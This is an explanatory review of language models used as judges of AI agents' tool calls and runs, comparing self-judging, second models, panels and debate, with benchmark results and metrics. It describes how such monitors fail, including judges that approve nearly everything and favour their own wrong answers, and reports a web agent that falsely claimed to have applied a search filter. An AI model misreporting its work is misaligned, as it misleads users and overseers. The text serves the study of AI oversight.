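# Language models as judges of agent actions: self-judging, second models, panels and debate compared

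## What does it mean for a language model to judge an agent's action?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are software functions such as a database search or an email client. The model writes a tool call, a structured request with a function name and a value for each argument. A surrounding program runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next call. The full record of the run, with its messages, calls and results, is the trajectory. A judge is a language model that a developer uses to rate or approve some part of the trajectory. It may assess whether a call was correct, whether it was safe, or whether the run did what the user wanted.

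The practice comes from chatbot evaluation. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted a cheap substitute for human raters. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, they showed OpenAI's GPT-4 two replies to the same question and asked which was better, a method they called "LLM-as-a-judge", the name still used today. On the opening turn of their 80 test conversations, GPT-4 and human experts agreed on the winner in 85% of the votes that were not ties, while pairs of humans agreed in 81%. With ties included, agreement falls to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

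Those figures are about which chat reply people prefer. A tool call's argument, by contrast, either identifies the right record or doesn't, and a judge that agrees with people about prose may still be unable to tell which.

### One call and the ways it can be wrong

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, give an example that will do for most of what follows. A user wants to rent a car at Perth Airport and return it at Brisbane Airport. The agent runs two location searches and a rental search, gets back a long list of cars, and proposes this call:

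`Vehicle_Details({"vehicle_id": "657356933"})`

The call is correct. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 3,808 synthetic business workflows, distinguishes four ways a plan of calls can fail, and the car rental could have failed in any of them. The agent could have picked the wrong tool and searched for locations a third time. It could have passed the ID of another car. It could have asked for vehicle details before the rental search, when it had no ID to pass. Or it could have dropped part of the request and priced a car that goes back to Perth.

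The four metrics leave out unsafe effects. `Vehicle_Details` only reads data, so little can go wrong. But an agent could choose a suitable tool, fill in every argument correctly and still do damage, for example by booking the car and charging a card before the user had confirmed.

Researchers define even plain errors differently. Verma and colleagues tell the judge to check the names of arguments and forbid it to look at their values, so a call with the wrong car's number gets full marks as long as the argument is named `vehicle_id`. Ma and colleagues instead ask the judge whether each argument's value is right, one argument at a time. Both groups report accuracy for "tool-call judges", but their figures measure different things.

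The order of an agent's actions can also be hard to judge. In one record that Verma and colleagues print, a user asks whether a purchase of $184.73 looks unusual for them. In the answer key, the first call computes how unusual the timing is, the second computes how unusual the amount is, and the third combines the two. The agent made the same three calls with the first two swapped. A scoring program, which counts the positions where the agent's function name matches the key, gave it 0.33 for order, while the model judge gave it 1.0. Neither of the swapped calls depends on the other's result, so the judge's score seems more sensible, but the benchmark counts the difference as misalignment by the judge.

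Verma and colleagues also had a human check the scoring program on 120 hard records. The human agreed with 92.7% of its scores overall but only 82.5% of those for arguments, mostly because the program marks down extra arguments even when the function accepts them. Some of a judge's measured error therefore comes from mistakes in the program's scores, which serve as the answer key.

### Before the call runs, or after the run is over

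A judge can act as a guard, checking a proposed tool call before it runs. It sees the request, some of the history and the proposed call, but not what the call will return. If it flags the call, the surrounding program can block the call, send it back to the agent or ask a person. A judge that scores a finished trajectory is too late to prevent any of the actions, but it also sees what the calls returned, so it can tell that a search came back empty or that a payment went through twice.

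Mistakes also have different consequences in the two jobs. When a judge acts as a guard, a false alarm blocks a good action and a miss lets a bad one through, perhaps with irreversible effects. When a judge scores finished runs for a leaderboard, a mistake shifts an average slightly. Developers also use judges as reward models, whose scores steer an agent's training. Verma and colleagues point out that an error there is worse than a wrong number in a report because it changes what the agent learns to aim for.

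A judge can assess a finished run by its outcome alone or by the steps the agent took. Yu (2025) argues in *When AIs Judge AIs*, a review of the field, that a final pass or fail leaves out how and why an agent succeeded. Some judges that assess the steps are themselves agents with tools, so they can open a file to check whether the agent changed it. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that work in the live environment in this way, whereas earlier benchmarks had judges assess agent trajectories.

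The judge can score one item ("is this vehicle ID right?") or compare two ("which of these IDs is right?"). A guard usually checks one proposed call, so it needs a score for a single item. If both IDs are wrong, a comparison still picks one unless the prompt allows the answer "neither". Comparing every pair of ten agents also takes 45 comparisons per task. However, Zheng and colleagues expected single scores to drift more than comparisons when the judge model changes.

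When a judge compares two replies, their order can affect its verdict. Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar replies, then the same replies in reverse order. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. These models are long out of date, and the replies were close enough that humans could not always tell them apart, but it is still sensible to ask in both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same. With either form of question, the developer can also give the judge a reference, which is text stating the correct action or value. Benchmarks include such text, but a guard in a live system normally lacks it, since a developer who already knew the right vehicle ID would not need the judge.

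### Five arrangements

Suppose model A wrote the `Vehicle_Details` call discussed earlier. There are five common arrangements for deciding whether the call should run.

1. Model A judges its own call. This is the self-judge. The developer can put the question in the same conversation, straight after the call, or paste the call into a fresh conversation with no sign of who wrote it.
2. Model A gets the same question several times, with some randomness in its output, and the majority answer stands. The usual name for this is self-consistency. The degree of agreement can also serve as a confidence signal, so that a 3–2 split goes to a person and a 5–0 vote does not.
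3. Model B, a different model, judges the call. This is a cross-model judge.
4. Models B, C and D each give a verdict without seeing the others', and the program takes the majority or averages the scores. This is a panel. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) is an early proposal of the kind, for grading generated text.
5. Models B, C and D give verdicts, read one another's reasons, and revise over one or more rounds before a final verdict. This is a debate.

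The self-judge is the simplest to set up because it needs no second model. However, whatever led A to the wrong car may also lead A to approve it. A may also rate its own output above other models' output, a tendency called self-preference. Zheng and colleagues looked for this tendency in 2023 but could not determine whether it was present. Repeated sampling corrects for mistakes A makes occasionally, but not for a mistake A makes every time. A second model may or may not share that mistake. The same uncertainty applies to panels, since a vote among three models helps only to the extent that they make mistakes on different calls.

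In practice, these arrangements overlap. Yu describes a debate system called CourtEval, in which a grader scores a text, a critic attacks the score, a defender answers, and the grader then revises. Prompts define the roles, so one model could play all of them. If that model also produced the action, the debate is a form of self-judging. Yu also groups averaging over several runs of one model with averaging over several models. Testing whether a different model adds anything requires separating the two, and a result for "multi-agent judging" is hard to interpret without knowing which models took part.

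### Three things called "consistency"

Researchers use the word "consistency" for at least three quantities, and a high value of one is weak evidence about the others.

Agreement among an agent's sampled actions measures how consistently the model proposes the same action, without using a judge. If we run model A ten times from the same point in the car conversation, and it proposes vehicle 657356933 nine times and another car once, agreement is 90%. High agreement doesn't mean the action is correct, because the model can propose the wrong car in all ten runs.

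Another way to produce a verdict is to ask a judge "is this call right?" five times about the same call and take the majority answer.

A judge's test-retest reliability is the share of cases in which it gives the same verdict when asked the same question again, whether or not the verdict is right. A judge that approves every call therefore has perfect test-retest reliability.

A judge can be equally consistent whether it is usually right or usually wrong. Suppose it flags a certain wrong call with probability 0.8 each time, independently. Two verdicts agree 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), and a majority of five flags the call 94% of the time. If the probability is instead 0.2, two verdicts still agree 68% of the time, but a majority of five flags the call only 6% of the time. Majority voting makes the judge's more frequent verdict even more likely, whether or not that verdict is correct.

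Verma and colleagues varied one judge's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, and found that its average closeness to the answer key moved by at most 0.6 percentage points. They treat this as an upper bound on variation from run to run. That may be fair for averages, but it isn't for single verdicts, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the average. This matters for a guard, which acts on single verdicts. To measure test-retest reliability directly, they plan to run each judge twice on the same records and count the flips.

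Zheng and colleagues use "consistency" to mean that a verdict stays the same when the order of two replies is swapped. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but they warned that high consistency may not mean high accuracy, a warning that applies to every sense of the word.

### Measuring whether the judge is right

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls and 50 of them are wrong. A judge flags 40 of the wrong calls and 95 of the correct ones.

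| | Judge flags the call | Judge approves the call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call is wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Call is right | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, which here is 40 plus 855 out of 1,000, or 89.5%. A judge that approves everything would have an accuracy of 95% on the same actions. When errors are rare, accuracy can therefore rank a judge that catches no errors above one that catches four in five.

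Recall is the share of wrong calls that the judge catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 40 of 135, or about 30%, so about seven in ten flags are false alarms. Both measures depend on which class counts as "positive". If the judge's task is to recognise correct calls, the same table gives a recall of 90% and a precision of 98.8%, so a published precision figure means little unless the reader knows which class was treated as positive.

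Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for the amount expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.895, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge assigned its 135 flags at random, which is $0.05 \times 0.135 + 0.95 \times 0.865 \approx 0.829$. Kappa is therefore about 0.39, while the judge that approves everything gets 0. Researchers also use kappa to measure agreement between two judges, without comparing either to the truth. In *AgentJudgeBench*, pairs of judges that could see the answer key gave the same score 79.1% of the time on average, but their mean kappa was only 0.42, because judges give full marks so often that they would frequently agree by chance.

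Kappa, like precision and accuracy, has the weakness that it can change with the share of calls that are wrong, even when the judge is just as good. If 500 of the 1,000 calls were wrong and the judge still caught 80% of bad calls and flagged 10% of good ones, precision would rise to 89% and kappa to 0.70, while accuracy would fall to 85%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging the judge's success rates on wrong and right items. In the example, that average is 85% at either error rate, and the judge that approves everything gets 50%.

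Their reasoning is about comparing models. A judge that catches a share $r$ of the bad items and falsely flags a share $f$ of the good ones turns a true error rate $x$ into a measured rate of $rx + f(1-x)$. The judge in the table would report 13.5% errors for an agent with a true error rate of 5%, and 17% for one with a true rate of 10%. It multiplies the true gap of 5 points by $r - f = 0.7$, giving a measured gap of 3.5 points. Balanced accuracy increases with $r - f$.

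A judge used as a guard may need a different metric. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 items, 83 of them violations. The first catches 63 violations with 133 false alarms, and the second catches 47 with 69. The first has higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%) but lower plain accuracy (85% against 90%). It finds 16 more violations and raises 64 more false alarms, so it is the better guard only if missing a violation is more than four times as bad as raising a false alarm, which no general-purpose metric can determine.

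Many judges return a score instead of a yes or no, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a call passes. Ma and colleagues use the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as its first word as the score. On one of their benchmarks, accepting 80% of correct values requires a threshold of 0.002 for the open model Qwen3-8B and 0.631 for CLM, a model built to return probabilities. Comparing the two models at a shared threshold of 0.5 would therefore mostly measure the difference between their scoring scales.

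AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct call scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has $50 \times 950 = 47{,}500$ pairs of one correct and one incorrect call. For a judge that only answers yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, here 0.85.

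A guard in use still needs a threshold, though, and a good AUROC does not guarantee a tolerable number of false alarms at that threshold. Ma and colleagues describe a subtler problem. If a judge gives lower scores to every call of a certain kind, right and wrong alike, AUROC within that kind can stay the same, but a guard that uses one threshold for all calls will reject more good calls of that kind.

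## How accurate are model judges on tool calls and agent runs?

A developer's choice of judge matters little unless some models can judge agent actions well, so general accuracy comes first. The main evidence on tool calls is *AgentJudgeBench*, published in August 2026. In four other studies, models judged whole runs, in which agents used websites, phones, research tools and desktop programs.

### Plans of tool calls

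Verma and colleagues built their 3,808 workflows automatically. Starting from a business area, such as IT support or contract management, their software produced a scenario, a list of 8 to 19 tools, a user's request and an answer key of the two to five calls that fulfil it. The software also wrote each request at three levels of vagueness (easy, medium and hard), all with the same answer key. The agent writes its whole plan at once without running any tools, so the judge never sees what a tool would have returned.

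The plans came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and four open models, SmolLM3-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. The six judges were GPT-5.4 again, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the open models QwQ-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge read the request, the tool descriptions and the plan, then scored the plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of the four metrics (tools, argument names, order and coverage). It did this once with the answer key in its prompt and once without, since a live system would have no answer key.

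The headline measure is alignment, which is one minus the distance between the judge's score and the scoring program's, averaged over the four metrics:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\bigl(1-|p_m-\ell_m|\bigr)$$

Here $p_m$ is the program's score on metric $m$ and $\ell_m$ is the judge's. For the purchase of $184.73 discussed earlier, the program gave scores of 1, 1, 0.33 and 1 on the four metrics, and the judge gave 1 on all four, so the alignment is $(1+1+0.33+1)/4$, or about 83%.

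Alignment does not measure the share of errors a judge catches. A judge that gives full marks to everything catches no errors, but each term in its alignment becomes $1-|p_m-1| = p_m$, so its alignment equals the agent's average score. If the agent scores 84.5%, this judge's alignment is also 84.5%. Verma and colleagues give 50% as the expected alignment of an independent judge. That is about right for a judge that picks its marks at random, but constant full marks is a much harder baseline to beat. The table compares the full-marks baseline with the six real judges on hard requests, without the answer key.

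| Agent that wrote the plans | Alignment of a judge that always gives full marks | Alignment of the six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% |

The figures can shift by up to 1.5 points depending on how one averages over types of workflow, so differences of about a point mean little. On the plans of Llama-3.3-70B, the judges did practically no better than approving everything. They may still have caught some errors, because a judge that catches some bad plans but rejects some good ones can get the same score. On the plans of GPT-5.4 and SmolLM3-3B, all six judges did clearly better than that baseline, so they caught at least some bad plans.

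Alignment fell at each step from easy to hard requests for all 30 pairings of agent and judge, and it fell about 1.5 times as steeply without the key as with it. When GPT-5.4 judged without the key, its average alignment across the five agents fell from 91.0% on easy requests to 79.7% on hard ones. Much of this drop comes from the agents making more mistakes. Llama-3.3-70B's own score dropped by 11.6 points between easy and hard requests, while the six judges' alignment on its plans dropped by 10.5 to 11.3 points. The agent made more mistakes when the request was vague, and the judges mostly kept giving it high scores.

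Some of the hard requests may also no longer match their answer key. Verma and colleagues had three models check whether the hard version still called for the same tools in 198 of the rewritten sets. All three answered yes for only 76.8% of the sets, and most of the "no" answers came from GPT-5.4.

Verma and colleagues report that, on hard requests without the key, all six judges score about 77–82% for four of the five agents. The table shows a somewhat wider spread, but the judges are still close together. On Qwen3-32B's plans, only 0.6 points separate the best from the worst. They interpret this as a ceiling that the task's difficulty imposes on any judge. A simpler reading is that the judges approve nearly everything, so their scores all match the agent's own. Pairs of judges gave identical marks 92.6% of the time without the key, which Verma and colleagues attribute to a prompt that made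 full marks the default. However, changing that default moved the average by at most one point for the three strongest agents, which supports their interpretation.

The researchers also tried Prometheus 2, an open model trained specifically to grade text. It scored 58–62% on the same hard requests, far below the general-purpose judges and below the full-marks baseline for every agent. Its training in grading text evidently did not carry over to tool calls.

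In the human check of the scoring program, only one person looked at each record, and they saw the program's scores first. Seeing the scores probably raises agreement, so the overall figure of 92.7% may be too high. Verma and colleagues then replaced the 35 scores (out of 480) that the annotators had rejected and measured the judges again, with the key in their prompts. GPT-OSS-120B came closest to the human verdicts, at 79.4%. QwQ-32B, which had come closest to the program's scores at 82.9%, fell to 74.3%.

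Changing 35 of 480 scores by at most 1 each can move a judge's average by at most 7.3 points, but four of the six judges fall by more than that, and Gemini 2.5 Pro falls by 10.2. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the human-based ranking is weak evidence for choosing one judge over another.

### Whole runs on websites and phones

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs from web agents, using four models and five existing task suites. Six experts recorded whether each run succeeded, whether the agent took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated actions in a loop. A second expert also labelled a subset of the runs, and the two experts agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

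They then tested 12 judges. The best was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which read the agent's actions and reasoning together with a text version of the final page. It identified successful runs with 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed.

The suites' own rule-based checkers made the opposite mistake and often rejected successful runs. Their precision was 83.8%, but their recall was only 55.9%. One checker required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. Both kinds of error can change how agents rank. On WebArena, one of the five suites, experts passed 42.3% of GPT-4o's runs and 33.3% of those by the open model Qwen2.5-VL, but the rules and the GPT-4o judge both ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher.

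Many of the judge's mistakes came from accepting the agent's claims. In one run, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, and the judge concluded that the agent had bought it.

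The question about side effects is probably the closest to the one a safety guard has to answer. Lù and colleagues report detailed results on it only for GPT-4o mini, a small model with modest abilities even at the time. Only about 7% of its side-effect flags were correct, whatever combination of page text and screenshot it received. A guard with that precision would be unusable, but one weak model is thin evidence about guards in general.

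Judges were more accurate on phone tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 judges, made by combining six judging methods with five models, on 931 runs by four agents across 68 Android apps. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The agents had succeeded in 52.8% of the runs. Two to four of the nine human annotators labelled each run, with 88.4% agreement between pairs, and settled disagreements by discussion.

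The most accurate method was also the simplest. It shows the judge the task, the actions and up to 48 screenshots, and it reached 90.9% with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 90.8% with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Across all 30 judges, the choice of method explained 49% of the variance in accuracy and the choice of model explained 21%. Without the two weakest methods, the choice of method explained 11% and the choice of model 49%. Wang and colleagues call this second calculation a side analysis because they chose which methods to drop based on their results. Still, it suggests that once the method is reasonable, most of the remaining gain comes from the model.

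Two models can also make opposite errors. The researchers looked at runs that at least four of the five older methods got wrong. There were 48 with GPT-5-mini, including 30 successes that the judges rejected, and 78 with Qwen2.5-VL, including 71 failures that the judges passed. Only 22 runs were in both groups. GPT-5-mini tended to miss evidence from the middle of a run because it relied on the last screenshot, whereas Qwen2.5-VL overlooked conditions in the request (such as the *nearest* car park) or accepted a half-finished job.

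These differences carry over into training. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent four times, changing only the source of the reward. The agent reached a success rate of 45.4% on the easier tasks with GPT-5-mini as the judge, which was 92.2% accurate on these tasks. It reached 42.6% with GPT-5.2 and 39.9% with Qwen2.5-VL, both of which were 88.8% accurate. Training with the built-in rule checker produced 54.6%, but the same checker also graded the final result, so that figure is best taken as an upper bound. Three judges are too few to establish a general rule, but the most accurate one produced the highest success rate of the three, as one would expect.

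### Finding the faulty step

A run can fail because of one bad step among dozens, and a verdict on the whole run doesn't show whether the judge noticed that step. In *Time to REFLECT* (May 2026), Wang, He and colleagues tested whether judges notice a single error. They took runs by research agents, which search for sources and write a report, and had a model insert one error into a copy of each. The error was in the reasoning in 140 pairs, in the tool use in 132 and in the final report in 200. Two annotators confirmed that each altered copy contained the intended error and the original did not ($\kappa = 0.86$).

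Each of 14 judges scored the two versions separately, and a judge succeeded on a pair only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The highest success rates were 45.7% for reasoning errors (GPT-OSS-120B), and 54.5% for tool-use errors and 47.5% for reports (both GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's coding model).

Chance level here is below 50%, because a tie counts as a failure. A judge that gave each version a random whole number from 1 to 5 would succeed 40% of the time, and one that gave every run the same score would get 0%. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on reasoning errors, presumably because it seldom told the versions apart. The measure also doesn't distinguish ties from preferences for the corrupted copy. A judge that ties on half the pairs and is right on nearly all the others has missed many small errors, but it could have the same accuracy as a useless judge that prefers the corrupted copy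 half the time.

Within tool use, accuracy varied widely with the kind of error. GPT-5.4 got 10 of the 11 pairs with structural errors right, but only 20 of the 54 with groundedness errors, where a step isn't supported by the evidence gathered. Structural errors are often visible in the call itself, but to catch a groundedness error the judge has to compare the step with what the tools returned earlier. Showing the judge one step at a time raised accuracy on reasoning errors from 37.1% to 55.7% for GPT-5.4, and from 24.1% to 55.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. So part of the low overall score comes from judges missing small errors in long records.

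The most recent study, *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), has the most detailed human labels. It splits 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals that an agent must complete in order. For every step of the agents' runs, annotators labelled which subgoal the step aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal, producing 67,264 labels. Two people working independently agreed very well, with kappas from 0.847 for feasibility to 0.987 for the subgoal aimed at.

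The judges were three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), and each read a whole run with all its screenshots in a single request. The researchers measured agreement by macro-F1, which averages the F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so a judge cannot score well by always giving the more common answer. The following results compare Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, with a second human.

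| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second human |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it aim at? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Mean | 82.0 | 95.4 |

The judge is nearly as good as a person at recording what an agent got done, but much worse at recognising that the agent is stuck or attempting the impossible. More reasoning did not fix this. Humans labelled 15.3% of cases infeasible, while Sol labelled 9.7% infeasible with no reasoning and 5.1% with the most reasoning. The scores for the later questions are somewhat inflated, because a step counts towards a question only if the judge answered the previous one correctly.

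### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The best results range from 54.5% to 90.9%. The last column gives the result for a judge that always returns a favourable verdict.

| Study | Material | Measure | Best judge | Constant judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues | Hard plans by Llama-3.3-70B, no answer key | Alignment | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Lù and colleagues | Web runs | Precision for success | 69.8% | about 27% |
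| Wang and colleagues | Phone runs | Accuracy | 90.9% | 52.8% |
| *Time to REFLECT* | Pairs with one tool-use error | Original scores strictly higher | 54.5% | 0% |
| *OSWorld-Pro* | Steps in desktop runs | Mean macro-F1 | 82.0 | below 50 |

An 84.6% in the first row is therefore a much poorer result than a 69.8% in the second.

Web and phone runs seem the easiest to compare, since in both cases the judge decides whether a run succeeded. But precision shifts with the share of runs that really did succeed, which was about 27% in the three web suites for which Lù and colleagues break down the experts' verdicts by agent, roughly half the share on phones. The best phone judge passes 96.3% of successes and about 15.3% of failures, which gives it a precision of 87.6% on its own benchmark. If those two rates stayed the same and only 27% of runs succeeded, its precision would be

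$$\frac{0.963 \times 0.27}{0.963 \times 0.27 + 0.153 \times 0.73} \approx 0.70$$

This is almost exactly GPT-4o's figure on the web. GPT-4o's precision and recall imply an accuracy of roughly 86% on the web runs, within the range of the phone judges. The 2026 judge is still better because it recognises more of the successes, but the gap is much smaller than it looks when comparing 69.8 with 90.9. The tasks also differ, so even this comparison is rough.

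### How old are the judges?

None of the five studies tested the best models available in October 2026 as judges. The web results are the most dated, because they come from GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in early 2025 but are now several generations behind. The phone study used mostly small or mid-range models from 2025. Verma and colleagues ran their study in April 2026, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were no longer new by then, and the model they call GPT-5.4 is a preview version of GPT-5 without a public version number. *Time to REFLECT* covers stronger models from the first half of 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. *OSWorld-Pro* used the most recent judge, GPT-5.6, but covers only that model family because models from other developers failed on requests containing hundreds of screenshots.

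Newer models would probably do better on most of these tests, but it's hard to say by how much. A stronger model isn't always a stronger judge. In *Time to REFLECT*, GPT-OSS-120B found 45.7% of the reasoning errors, while Claude Opus 4.7 found 19.3%. In *OSWorld-Pro*, moving from the smallest GPT-5.6 model to the middle one raised the mean score by 5.2 points, and moving from the middle one to the largest added only 1.1. Agents are improving too, and in *AgentJudgeBench* the judges had the smallest advantage over approving everything when the plans came from the agent that made the fewest mistakes.

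## Do models favour their own output, and when is that an error?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above other models' output. It could lead a self-judge to approve a bad tool call just because it wrote the call. But a good model's output is often better than the alternative, and in those cases the preference is correct. Most research on self-preference since 2024 has tried to separate the deserved part of the preference from the undeserved part. Nearly all the evidence concerns text and code answers, not tool calls.

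Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions, and A then picks the better answer to each question without seeing who wrote which. (Hiding authorship excludes self-attribution bias, a separate effect in which a judge is more lenient towards an action that the conversation presents as its own.) A picks its own answer 70 times. This raw win rate doesn't show whether A is biased. If A's answers are better on 70 questions, a perfect judge could give the same result, and if they are better on 90, A is underrating its own answers.

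Now suppose an answer key shows that A deserves to win only 60 times. A has given itself 10 wins too many, but it could have done so in very different ways:

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Picks its own answer when that answer is better (60 questions) | 60 | 48 |
| Picks its own answer when that answer is worse (40 questions) | 10 | 22 |
| Total wins it gives itself | 70 | 70 |

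The second judge prefers its own answer in 55% of the cases where that answer is worse, compared with 25% for the first. It also overlooks 12 of its own good answers, so its two kinds of error partly cancel. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write the excess as

$$\text{excess} = (1-a)\,h - a\,(1-l)$$

where $a$ is the share of questions the judge deserves to win, $h$ is how often it prefers its own answer when that answer is worse, and $l$ is how often it prefers its own answer when that answer is better. For the first judge this gives $0.4 \times 0.25 - 0 = 0.10$, and for the second $0.4 \times 0.55 - 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.10$. The harmful rate $h$ matters most for a self-judge, because it measures how often the judge fails to see that its own output is the worse one.

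### Questions with known answers

The simplest way to test whether a judge is right to prefer its own answers is to use questions with known answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave 11 open models 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions and a set of short programming tasks. Each model then compared its own answers with those of seven other models, ranging from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. It saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

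Most of the measured self-preference was deserved. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest judge, preferred its own answer in 55.2% of all maths comparisons. When exactly one of the two answers was correct and the judge chose its own, that choice was correct 97.3% of the time. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three kinds of task.

Self-preference is harmful when a model prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one. On maths problems that Qwen2.5-72B got wrong and its opponent got right, it preferred its own answer 86.2% of the time, compared with 32.7% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. On knowledge questions, the rates were 73.5% and 30.1%. Stronger models give fewer wrong answers, but they seem more likely to prefer those answers to correct ones.

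The 86.2% is less reliable than it looks because it weights all seven opponents equally. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer every time against five of them, but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. The weaker models rarely solve a problem that a 72-billion-parameter model gets wrong, so some of those 100% figures probably come from only a few problems.

### Gold judgments for open-ended answers

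Many tasks have no answer key. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a "gold judgment", the majority view of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) that wrote none of the answers. Its DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judgment gives them. In the example above, the score would be 70% minus 60%, or 10 points.

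They justify the score with a simple model. Let $\delta$ be the true quality gap between the two answers, $b$ the judge's bias towards itself, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The biased judge prefers itself with probability $\sigma(\delta + b)$ and an unbiased one with probability $\sigma(\delta)$, so the score is the average of

$$\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta) \approx \sigma'(\delta)\, b$$

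when the bias is small. The quality gap doesn't drop out completely, though. A bias of $b = 0.4$ adds 9.9 points when the answers are equally good ($\delta = 0$) but only 1.5 points when the judge's answer is much better ($\delta = 3$). DBG scores from lopsided match-ups will therefore look reassuringly small. The reasoning model QwQ-32B, for instance, scored only 0.6 points, but the gold judgment already gave it 92.4% of the wins, so it could not have scored more than 7.6.

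The gold judgment changed some conclusions. On 500 everyday instructions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave itself 52.3% of the wins against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which would suggest mild favouritism if the gold judgment had not given it 54.5%. Across sizes of Qwen2.5, the bias score fell from 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model, and the researchers concluded that larger models are less biased.

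In a check on 100 instructions, the gold judgments agreed with human annotators about the better answer only 74% of the time. The overall win rates were closer (66% against 63%) because disagreements in opposite directions cancelled out. But that 3-point gap is still larger than some of the DBG scores, so a score of 2 points is hard to distinguish from zero.

### Favouritism or bad judging?

A bigger problem with the DBG score is that a judge can score highly by guessing. A judge that picks at random gives itself half the wins. If it is a very weak model that deserves only 8% of them, its DBG score is 42 points, although it has no preference for itself. The harmful rate has the same flaw, because a judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a correct solution, whoever wrote it.

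Roytburg and colleagues added the missing control in January 2026. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than the opponent's, replaced the judge's answer with a different model's answer that was also worse, and asked the judge to compare again. The judge's own answer is absent from the second comparison, so only the difference between the two results counts as favouritism. The second judge in the example preferred its own worse answer on 22 of 40 questions. If it also prefers the substitute on 20 of the 40, the difference is 2 questions, or 5 percentage points instead of 55.

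They reran four earlier studies this way, including both of those above, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, the control explained 89.6% of the measured bias. The remaining bias was still statistically significant in about half of the combinations of judge and task, and it was zero or negative in roughly four in ten.

With this control, the trend among the Qwen2.5 models reverses, and the larger models favour themselves more. On everyday instructions, the 0.5-billion-parameter model gave its own worse answers a 49.8% chance of winning, about the same as a coin flip, and its surplus was −0.2 points. Its huge DBG score therefore seems to have come from guessing. The 14-billion and 32-billion models had surpluses of 9.2 and 11.9 points.

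The 10.4% average also understates what remains in strong models:

| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | Probability of preferring its own worse answer | Surplus over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Knowledge questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Programming | 25.8% | 10.3 points |

Between 31% and 40% of the measured bias remains here, although this is based on only 20 to 50 wrong answers per task. The maths figure is lower than the 86.2% reported earlier partly because Roytburg and colleagues average the judge's probabilities instead of counting its verdicts. By contrast, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points *less* likely to choose their own losing news summaries than those of other models. The summaries substituted for GPT-4's came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better.

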